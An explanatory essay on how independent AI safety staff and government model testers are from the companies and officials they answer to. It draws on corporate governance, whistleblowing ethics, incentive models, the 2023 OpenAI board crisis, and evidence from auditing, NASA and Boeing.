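# The loyalty and independence of AI safety staff in companies and government

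## Who are the safety staff, and what does independence mean?

AI safety staff are people employed to assess or reduce the dangers of AI models. Many work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for governments and test the same models from outside the companies. In both cases, a finding can harm the employer's interests, because a company may have to delay a product and a government may have to admit that a technology it has promoted is dangerous.

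Suppose a tester at one of these companies discovers, four days before a launch, that the new model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a pathogen. She reports this to the head of research, who wants the launch to go ahead. He tells the board's directors, who have no one else to ask, that the remaining risk is small.

Schuett (2023) writes in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that many directors work part-time and rely on what senior managers tell them, and that a head of research whose career would gain from a release may play down its risks. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board (the principal) is responsible for the risk while the executives (its agents) do the work and have the information. Honest testing does not solve this problem on its own, because a tester's findings also have to reach someone who has the power to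 act and does not lose by acting.

### What safety staff do and what power they hold

Job titles often don't show how much power safety staff have. Some only advise, and managers can proceed against their advice. Others must be consulted before a release under the company's rules, but the company can still release the model if their assessment is unfavorable. A few hold stop authority, the formal power to delay or forbid the training, internal use or release of a model. These powers depend largely on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The table gives only the common pattern because companies differ.

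| Group | Main work | Usual power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Study how models come to behave dangerously and how training could prevent it | Advise |
| Model testers | Measure whether a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network | Advise; must be consulted where the framework makes a test a condition of release |
| Safeguards teams | Build and run the filters and monitoring that limit misuse | Must be consulted where the framework requires safeguards before release |
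| Compliance and risk officers | Check that the company keeps the law and its own framework | Must be consulted; some sign off on releases |
| Board committees | Oversee management | Anything from advice to stop authority |
| Government testers | Test models for dangers to national security and the public | Advise in the United States and Britain; the EU body has powers under statute |

The right to be consulted can give safety staff very little influence. For example, a framework may require a company to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but let an executive decide what the results mean. The executive doesn't have to agree with the staff who ran the test.

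Safeguards teams face a different difficulty because their safeguards are never completely effective. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, miss a measurable share of harmful requests and become less effective as attackers learn. Controls on a model's behaviour also do nothing against a thief who copies the model itself. Someone therefore has to decide how much failure to tolerate, and that decision is easier to sway than a yes-or-no finding.

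Board committees vary most. Schuett notes that an ethics board, a body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, may be inside or outside the company, may advise directors or oversee releases, and may or may not make binding decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one of the stronger ones because it can halt a release. Meta's Oversight Board, perhaps the best known, reviews content on Facebook and Instagram, not whether a model is dangerous.

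### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished two kinds of independence, and both apply to AI safety staff. Independence in fact means being able to reach and report a judgment without interference from those who would gain from a different one. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that judgment.

A person can have independent judgment without being free of ties, and vice versa. A tester who owns shares in her employer may report a damning result in full, while an official who owns none may soften a report because a minister would dislike it. Outsiders can seldom observe a person's judgment directly, so they go by the ties, which they can see.

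The US testing centre, a small unit of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gives a current example. Two unnamed former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the centre's findings could be changed or withheld in deference to the technology industry. That would be a failure of independence in fact. The informal arrangement damages the appearance of independence straight away, since a reader of the centre's next finding cannot tell whether the White House influenced it. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because even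 a fully independent tester may change nothing if nobody in power listens to it.

It is also impractical to remove every tie, because people learn to test frontier models largely by working at the companies that build them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity to lead the US centre, but White House officials still worried about his links to the company. A rule strict enough to remove all such doubts would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

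### Five parts of independence

The word "independent" is too broad for comparing one body with another. It helps to ask who appoints and dismisses the assessors, who pays them, who controls their access to information, who may publish, and who must act on a finding.

Appointment and dismissal come first because whoever controls them can undo the other protections. In Schuett's account, an internal audit team checks a company's risk management on the board's behalf, its head reports to the board's audit committee, and senior managers cannot interfere with its work. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had no such protections, and the company shut it down a week after announcing it.

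Pay includes salary, bonus and, at many AI companies, equity, which gains value when a launch goes well. Outside auditors also face financial pressure, because a company that pays for its own audit can choose another firm next time. A public body depends on its budget. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. A small budget can limit what testers find even if nobody pressures them.

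Gomez and colleagues sort the information an assessor might see into four kinds. Structural information covers policies and organisation charts, and procedural information covers internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from staff interviews, incident records and internal test results, and technical information comes from the models' evaluations, logs and code. An assessor who sees only policies and charts can check what a company has promised but will learn little about what it does. Access to information often conflicts with the first two parts of independence. Schuett observes that companies are reluctant to show sensitive research to outsiders, so insiders usually see more, but the company hires and pays those insiders and can dismiss them.

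People outside the company or ministry can use a finding only if safety staff have the right to publish it. By November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help other attackers. Independence depends on who decides what stays secret and whether the contents would embarrass that person.

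The last part, the duty to act, is often the weakest. A duty to receive a report is much weaker than a duty to follow it. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that accompanies the EU's AI Act, must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately. They must also report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment. In the hypothetical case above, such a rule might have given the directors a second source of information, but it would not by itself have stopped the launch.

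### The three lines of defence

Many industries divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defence. In a bank, the first line is the lending staff, who take risks every day and must manage them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the lenders. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and argued that it could expose gaps in risk coverage and help the board oversee management.

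In an AI company, the first line consists of the researchers and engineers who train models and turn them into products. Safeguards teams mostly belong there too, because the filters they build are part of the product, and so do safety researchers who shape how a model is trained. Compliance and risk officers form the second line. Model testers are harder to classify because their role depends on whom they report to. They work as a second line if they answer to a chief risk officer, but are closer to a first line checking itself if they answer to the head of research, whatever the company calls them. The board sits above all three lines, and government testers are outside them.

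Schuett describes the third line's task as supervising the supervisors. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment, for instance by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

This line was also the most clearly missing. In 2023 Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all had one at the corporate level. Two and a half years later, Gomez and colleagues wrote that outside checks still dealt mainly with particular model abilities and security certifications. They saw little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

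A political agreement may now fill part of the gap. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee overseeing those teams to meet by 31 January 2027. As planned, this resembles a second line with independent oversight. How much it adds will depend on the five parts, starting with who appoints the committee.

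The case for internal audit in AI rests more on analogy than on results. Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits, and that they depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to spot bad practice. An audit team also costs money and slows work down.

### Government testers and the law

The three public bodies that matter most are the US testing centre, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission. The AI Office works under a statute, the AI Act, while the American and British bodies get most of their access because companies agree to give it.

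In May 2026 CAISI, as the US centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took part, but its count leaves out Meta. Microsoft has also signed an agreement with the British institute, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026).

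This is better access than many outside assessors get, but the companies can refuse it. President Donald Trump kept it voluntary in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models count, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. A federal tester who found the pathogen capability four days before launch could warn the company, but the company would decide whether to release the model.

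Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works in practice. The White House finalised it in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). That month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

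At the start of December 2026, proposals for stronger federal powers were still only bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access before release, for a review of 30 days with a possible 30 more. Developers could generally release only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so the testers' legal power over a release would depend on having enough staff and money to finish the review on time.

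The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may change the prospects of all three bills.

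States are acting separately. On 18 November, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

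## To whom do a company's safety staff owe loyalty?

In most cases the company still decides whether to release a model, so much depends on what its safety staff do when managers dislike a finding. Staff may feel loyal to their employer, its stated mission, their profession or the public. Usually these loyalties lead to the same action, because a company that releases a dangerous model harms itself too. They conflict when a delay would cost the company money and the danger falls mainly on outsiders.

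The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging loyalty by conduct more than feeling. A loyal person stays committed even when it disadvantages them, although the other party can forfeit that commitment through serious failure. It is less clear whether anyone can be loyal to an ideal. Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, write that people can be loyal only to other people or groups. On their view, a tester who defies her manager over safety puts principle ahead of loyalty.

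### The employer

Under American and English law, employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty. They may not secretly work for a rival, make hidden profits from the job or pass on confidential information. Their duty to keep trade secrets continues after they leave.

*Employee Loyalty in Relation to the Whistleblower Directive* (Łaguna, 2021) argues that in Polish law this duty covers only the employer's lawful actions, so an employee who opposes unlawful conduct is not disloyal. Many countries also protect some disclosures by statute, and *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate* (Lewis, 2011) argues that such protection affects how we should think about trust and loyalty at work. But a limit based on lawfulness may not help AI safety staff much. Releasing a risky model is often legal, so a tester who believes her company is about to do something reckless may have no unlawful act to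 report.

The best argument for loyalty to the employer is that it helps safety staff do their work. Managers show unreleased models and incident records to people they trust. If a tester leaks a result, her colleagues may stop writing things down in front of her, and she may hear of the next danger too late to act. A head of research is also more likely to accept a two-week delay from someone who has supported earlier launches. Loyalty also leaves decisions to managers, who answer to a board. A tester who acts on her own view of the danger may be wrong, and nobody holds her accountable.

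The business ethicist Ronald Duska denied that employees owe a company any loyalty. As Corvino (2002) explains in *Loyalty in business?*, Duska argued that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment is not such a relationship. So for Duska, a whistleblower betrays no one. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he thought the whistleblower's real conflict was between what she owes society and what she owes herself, since she can expect reprisals.

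Corvino disputes both premises. Friends and teammates gain a lot from each other and are still loyal, and some employees make sacrifices that no contract requires. Even if Duska's argument fails, someone still has to show why a company deserves loyalty, which is hard when its owners, leaders and aims can all change within a few years.

Others take a middle position. Larmer argued in 1992 that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer, much as stopping a friend from doing something terrible can be an act of friendship. Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, warns managers not to seek whatever loyalty they can get, because loyalty is not always a virtue. For example, a head of research who picks testers for their personal devotion may get fewer warnings from them.

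### The mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim a purpose beyond profit, so staff can object to a launch by appealing to the company's own stated aims. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

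A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, but the Charter names nobody who could enforce this one for humanity. Anthropic's commitment has a firmer legal form because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors to balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of others the company affects. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so a tester who thinks they have it wrong cannot. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation too, and its directors must consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group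 Not For Private Gain (2026).

A mission statement rarely settles a dispute about a particular launch. A tester and her manager at OpenAI, for example, could both quote the company's Charter accurately in support of opposite positions. The tester could cite the passage about the risk that a competitive race would leave no time for adequate precautions, and the manager could cite the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society.

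Leaders can also change a company's stated mission and principles. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. He told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards of OpenAI's foundation and business accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it explicitly. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) kept the aim of benefiting all of humanity but left out the Charter's fiduciary duty and its promise to stop competing. Altman did write that the company should err on the side of caution under uncertainty, and that it would be open about changes to its principles. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so staff had two statements to appeal to.

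Formally, the board decides what the mission requires, and managers apply its decisions day to day. If a tester believes the board and managers have misread the mission, she can only be loyal to the mission as she reads it herself.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's board and its staff came to opposite conclusions about the mission in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. As directors of a nonprofit, they owed their duty to its mission. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that around midnight on Sunday, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced it was hiring both men.

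By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

The signatories presented their threat to resign as loyalty to the mission. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI employees threaten mass resignation over Altman’s dismissal* quotes them accusing the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The directors' position follows from the Charter, under which OpenAI might one day have to stop competing.

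Several other loyalties would have led people to sign the same letter, and nobody can tell them apart from the signatures alone. Staff demanded the return of particular leaders and were ready to follow them to Microsoft, a profit-making company with no such charter. This makes much more sense if they thought the mission depended on the team than if they thought it depended on the nonprofit's control. Colleagues mattered too. An early report, City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*, counted some 500 signatures, and as the number rose, anyone who refused to sign faced the prospect of staying behind in an almost empty company. Staff had a financial reason to sign as well, because a sale of employee shares that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion was under way, as Fortune also reported.

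Most signatories also knew less than the directors, who had explained little to the staff in 2023, so employees loyal to the mission had little basis for judging which side was serving it. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet he also signed the letter. At the same 2026 trial, a lawyer cited a former director's testimony that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman answered that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, DW reported.

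Loyalty to a mission is easier to see when the person stands to lose something by it. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. This suggests that he was sincere, although he could still have been wrong about what the mission required.

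The economist Albert Hirschman gave a general account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation in decline can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Exit usually takes less time and effort than voice. Loyalty makes members reluctant to leave, so they stay longer and are more likely to speak up. A credible threat to leave also gives their complaints more force. OpenAI's staff used the threat of exit as a form of voice, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made that threat credible and easy to carry out.

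Hirschman's account also gives worried safety staff a reason to stay, because managers hear fewer objections once the people most likely to object have gone. Critics of his framework usually object to its concept of loyalty, which the political theorist Brian Barry called an "ad hoc equation-filler". An observer can describe anyone who stays as loyal, whether they stay out of conviction or because their shares have not yet vested. Dowding, John and colleagues reviewed the later research in 2000 and tried to rebuild the framework instead of abandoning it. Even a repaired version would only predict what people do, so it would not establish whom safety staff ought to serve.

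### The profession

Engineers have a clearer rule than AI safety staff. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when their judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property. They must also refuse to sign plans that do not meet engineering standards. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* gives the priority of public health and safety over client confidentiality as an example of such guidance. Because engineers share these rules, a manager cannot easily dismiss a refusal to sign as a personal quirk, since any competent colleague should do the same.

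The duty does not extend to waste that poses no danger to the public. The society's ethics board considered an engineer at a defence company who kept objecting to what he said were a subcontractor's excessive costs and delays, until managers put him on three months' probation. He alleged no danger to the public, and the board concluded that he had an ethical right to continue objecting but no obligation to do so. In an earlier case, about a product that engineers believed to be unsafe, the board found that they could justifiably refuse to work on it, though it recognised that they would probably lose their jobs.

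AI safety work requires no licence, and no professional body can bar a tester from the field for falsifying a result or discipline a manager who asked her to do it. Testers also have few agreed standards to cite, since researchers still dispute how much help from a model should count as dangerous.

A licence would not solve all of this. Many American engineers in industry work without one, and a licensing exam for AI testers could lock in today's immature methods or exclude capable people who learned the work elsewhere. It is also doubtful that AI safety is a single profession yet, since its members come from machine learning, biology and computer security and disagree about which dangers matter most.

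### The public

The public has a strong claim to safety staff's loyalty because it bears much of the risk without having agreed to it or seen the test results. But staff can't determine from that claim alone when to break confidentiality. The philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for engineers to do so when he discussed the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision.

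In passages Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, De George says employees may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board. They have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

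AI safety staff would rarely meet De George's last condition, because a company might release the model anyway and a detailed public warning might show attackers what to try. His conditions would therefore often permit disclosure without requiring it, and they could permit it too late if the board does not meet before the launch.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis objects that this standard theory faces "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". Under the theory, a decent person can blow the whistle without unreasonable sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer heavily. Some well-known cases involved wrongdoing but no serious physical harm, and whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm they report.

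Davis's alternative, the complicity theory, holds that a person must disclose an organisation's serious moral wrongdoing if her work for the organisation would otherwise contribute to it. She needs good reason to believe this, but she does not have to show that disclosure will prevent harm, because her duty is to stop taking part in the wrong.

The main objection is that the theory makes a person's duty depend too much on whether they worked on the product. An engineer on another team who learned of the same danger would have no duty under the theory, having contributed nothing to the product. Defenders of the standard theory also reply that Davis misunderstood it and misread important cases such as the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

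### A request to soften a finding

In the earlier example, the tester finds the pathogen capability four days before launch. She describes the model's help as "substantial" in her draft, and her manager asks her to write "limited".

The request may be reasonable. If the model gave useful help in only three of forty trials, "substantial" could mislead the directors, and the best correction would be to report the numbers. But suppose it helped in most trials, and the manager mentions only the launch date and no new evidence.

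A tester loyal to her employer would follow reasonable instructions about what to test and whom to tell. But she owes that loyalty to the whole company, not just her manager, and the directors need an accurate report to protect it. If her manager disagrees with her report, she can keep her wording, invite him to add his disagreement under his own name, and ask for both to go to the board. If the directors then knowingly and lawfully accept the risk, loyalty to the employer gives her little reason to take the matter further.

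If she appeals to the mission, her manager may reply that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. That could be a good argument for launching, but the directors can weigh it only if they know the risk. If they read the finding and launch anyway, she has to choose between her interpretation of the mission and theirs.

A licensed engineer can refuse to sign a report, and she must notify an appropriate authority if managers overrule her and endanger lives. An AI tester can choose to follow the same rule, but her manager can give the report to a colleague who doesn't feel bound by it.

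If she puts the public first, De George would have her take the finding to the board before going outside the company. In Davis's view, changing the word would make her complicit in the launch, and refusing might not be enough if managers keep using her tests to assure others that the model is safe. Duska would say that she doesn't owe the company silence but may consider how disclosure would affect her own life.

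Each of these views implies that she should refuse to change the word. They differ mainly over what she should do if the directors read her finding and launch anyway, though her manager may keep it from them.

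## How do reporting lines, pay and deadlines affect safety judgments?

The tester may soften her wording, and so give the directors a milder report, without her manager ordering it. She may do so because she knows that he writes her appraisal, that he can give the next test to someone else, and that his own success depends on launching on time.

### Appraisals, equity and computing power

A head of research who must launch on time and also rates the testers' performance has a conflict of interest, even if he tries to be fair. A tester whose findings keep delaying launches can easily look slow or uncooperative to him, and both are legitimate reasons for a lower rating. Other testers will notice who gets promoted, so they may feel pressure not to delay launches even if he never threatens anyone.

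Aviation offers some evidence of how common such pressure can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, so they act for the regulator while Boeing pays and appraises them. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX. These figures don't show whether any staff approved something they should have rejected. Boeing later reorganised these employees' unit. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere but could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

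Equity adds to a manager's power because it usually vests over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose a tester holds $1 million in vested shares and expects another $300,000 to vest. She would lose about $13,000 on paper if a delay lowered the company's value by 1%, but $300,000 if her manager dismissed her. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but the most she can lose on them is their value, however much harm the model does to outsiders.

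Testers also need computing power and early access to models. If product teams control these, a safety team may get them late and have time for only some of its tests, even though nobody has refused a request. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

### A simple model of speaking up

An illustrative model, which does not come from data, helps to separate these pressures. A person speaks up if

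q × H > r × L

where q is the chance that speaking changes the decision, H is the value she places on avoiding the harm, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss that retaliation would bring.

Suppose the tester would give up $400,000 to prevent the harm and thinks her objection has a 10% chance of changing the decision. Speaking up is then worth $40,000 to her. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of retaliation, which would lose her $300,000, the expected cost is $90,000, so she stays silent. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

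| Change | Term affected | q × H | r × L | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40,000 | $90,000 | No |
| She can report directly to directors who can delay the launch | q rises to 25% | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Someone outside the launch team decides her appraisal and dismissal | r falls to 10% | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| The company lets her keep most of her unvested equity if she leaves | L falls to $100,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
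| She cares twice as much about the harm | H rises to $800,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | No |

With these numbers, hiring a tester with stronger convictions does not help, although it would if the other terms were slightly better. In this model, a legal ban on retaliation may also help less than expected. The ban lowers r only if managers expect someone to enforce it, and compensation that arrives three years later lowers L only a little for someone who has to pay rent now.

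The terms are not really separate. A manager most wants to avoid a finding that could stop a launch, so r may rise with q. The model also leaves out the harm of staying silent, which could be great for someone who accepts Davis's view that she would be complicit. It allows only two choices, but in practice she could write "limited" and put the trial results in an appendix.

People may also stay silent more often than the model predicts. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) examines why American accounting firms failed to stop scandals such as the one at the energy company Enron. An auditor who objects to a client's accounts faces an immediate loss of income and standing, while one who goes along risks a worse penalty that may never come. Moore and colleagues note that people tend to choose a gamble over a sure loss.

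### Deadlines

An objection is less likely to change a release decision in the last week before a deadline than a month earlier, because the company may by then have promised the model to customers. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 showing that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so the next deadline was never far away.

Deadlines also limit what testers can find. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in 7.5% of attempts, the rate that three successes in forty trials would suggest. A tester who runs forty trials has only about a 4% chance of seeing no dangerous help. If she has time for only ten, that chance rises to 46%. She could then honestly report seeing none, and a director might take this as reassurance.

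The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. NASA was trying to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date.

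The investigators also criticised the position of NASA's safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. Concerns about cost and schedule could therefore influence them without anyone intending it. The investigators recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. Their report is strong evidence of how pressure worked at NASA, but weaker evidence that another structure would have saved the crew, because they studied one accident and could not test a different reporting line.

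### How bad news softens on the way to the board

The same investigators noticed that the summaries that reached senior managers largely left out the engineers' uncertainty. This can happen without a cover-up. A manager with ten minutes to brief his superior leaves out the caveats, and his superior does the same when briefing someone more senior.

Suppose a tester's bad news must go through three managers to reach the board, and each manager passes it on 80% of the time. The board then hears it about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With only one manager in between, the board hears it 80% of the time. If the company keeps all three managers but adds a separate route to the board that works 80% of the time, the board hears the news about 90% of the time, provided the two routes fail independently.

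The real probabilities would depend on the finding. Managers have little reason to hold back a routine result, but they may hesitate to pass on one that threatens a launch. If three managers in a reporting line each pass on that kind of finding only half the time, one in eight reaches the board.

Some filtering is useful because directors would soon stop reading testers' worries if they received every one. Managers also catch mistakes, such as a test that seemed to reveal a dangerous ability only because someone had scored the answers wrongly. But managers who remove a real warning may believe, just as they would with a false alarm, that they are sparing the board a distraction.

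### Bias that nobody notices

So far the tester and her managers have known what the evidence meant and decided how much of it to report. Moore and colleagues think it is more common for professionals to gradually come to see the evidence as their clients would like, a process they call moral seduction. In their account, professionals pay more attention to facts that support the convenient conclusion and examine other facts more critically, while sincerely believing they are impartial.

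They imagine this developing over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it, partly to justify his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation because objecting would expose his previous mistakes, and by the fourth he is helping with a cover-up. An AI tester could follow a similar path if she accepted a shortened test for a minor update and then found it awkward to demand the full version for a much more capable model.

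An experiment with working auditors supports part of this theory. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

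The researchers assigned the roles, so the difference is evidence of cause and effect. It is modest, though, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the auditors had strong reasons to be careful. The consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. They also had no real client to please. A sentence in a questionnaire creates much weaker ties than an AI tester has after working with the product team for two years.

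In two further experiments, people without auditing experience acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. They could earn extra money if their estimates were close to those of neutral experts, but the estimates still favoured the side they had represented. This suggests they believed their own biased figures. Paying a tester to be accurate might therefore not be enough to remove her bias if she has already spent weeks helping to argue for a launch.

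Moore and his co-authors also suspected that people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. If so, testers should write their own conclusions before reading the product team's case for release. This is sensible, but the experiment with auditors doesn't support it. Some auditors had to work out the right accounting before they saw the company's version, and this made no significant difference.

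Evidence from real audits is also mixed. By 1999 the big accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from consulting and other non-audit services, often for companies whose accounts they also checked. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which high consulting fees seemed to bias auditors, and twice as many with evidence against this. They add that investigators who look only for deliberate corruption will miss unconscious bias, because it leaves no incriminating memos.

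### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that independence can change findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit by auditors they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules.

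The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The researchers inferred that many auditors were not taking all the required readings. Even the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

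Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

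Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules cut these false readings by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution.

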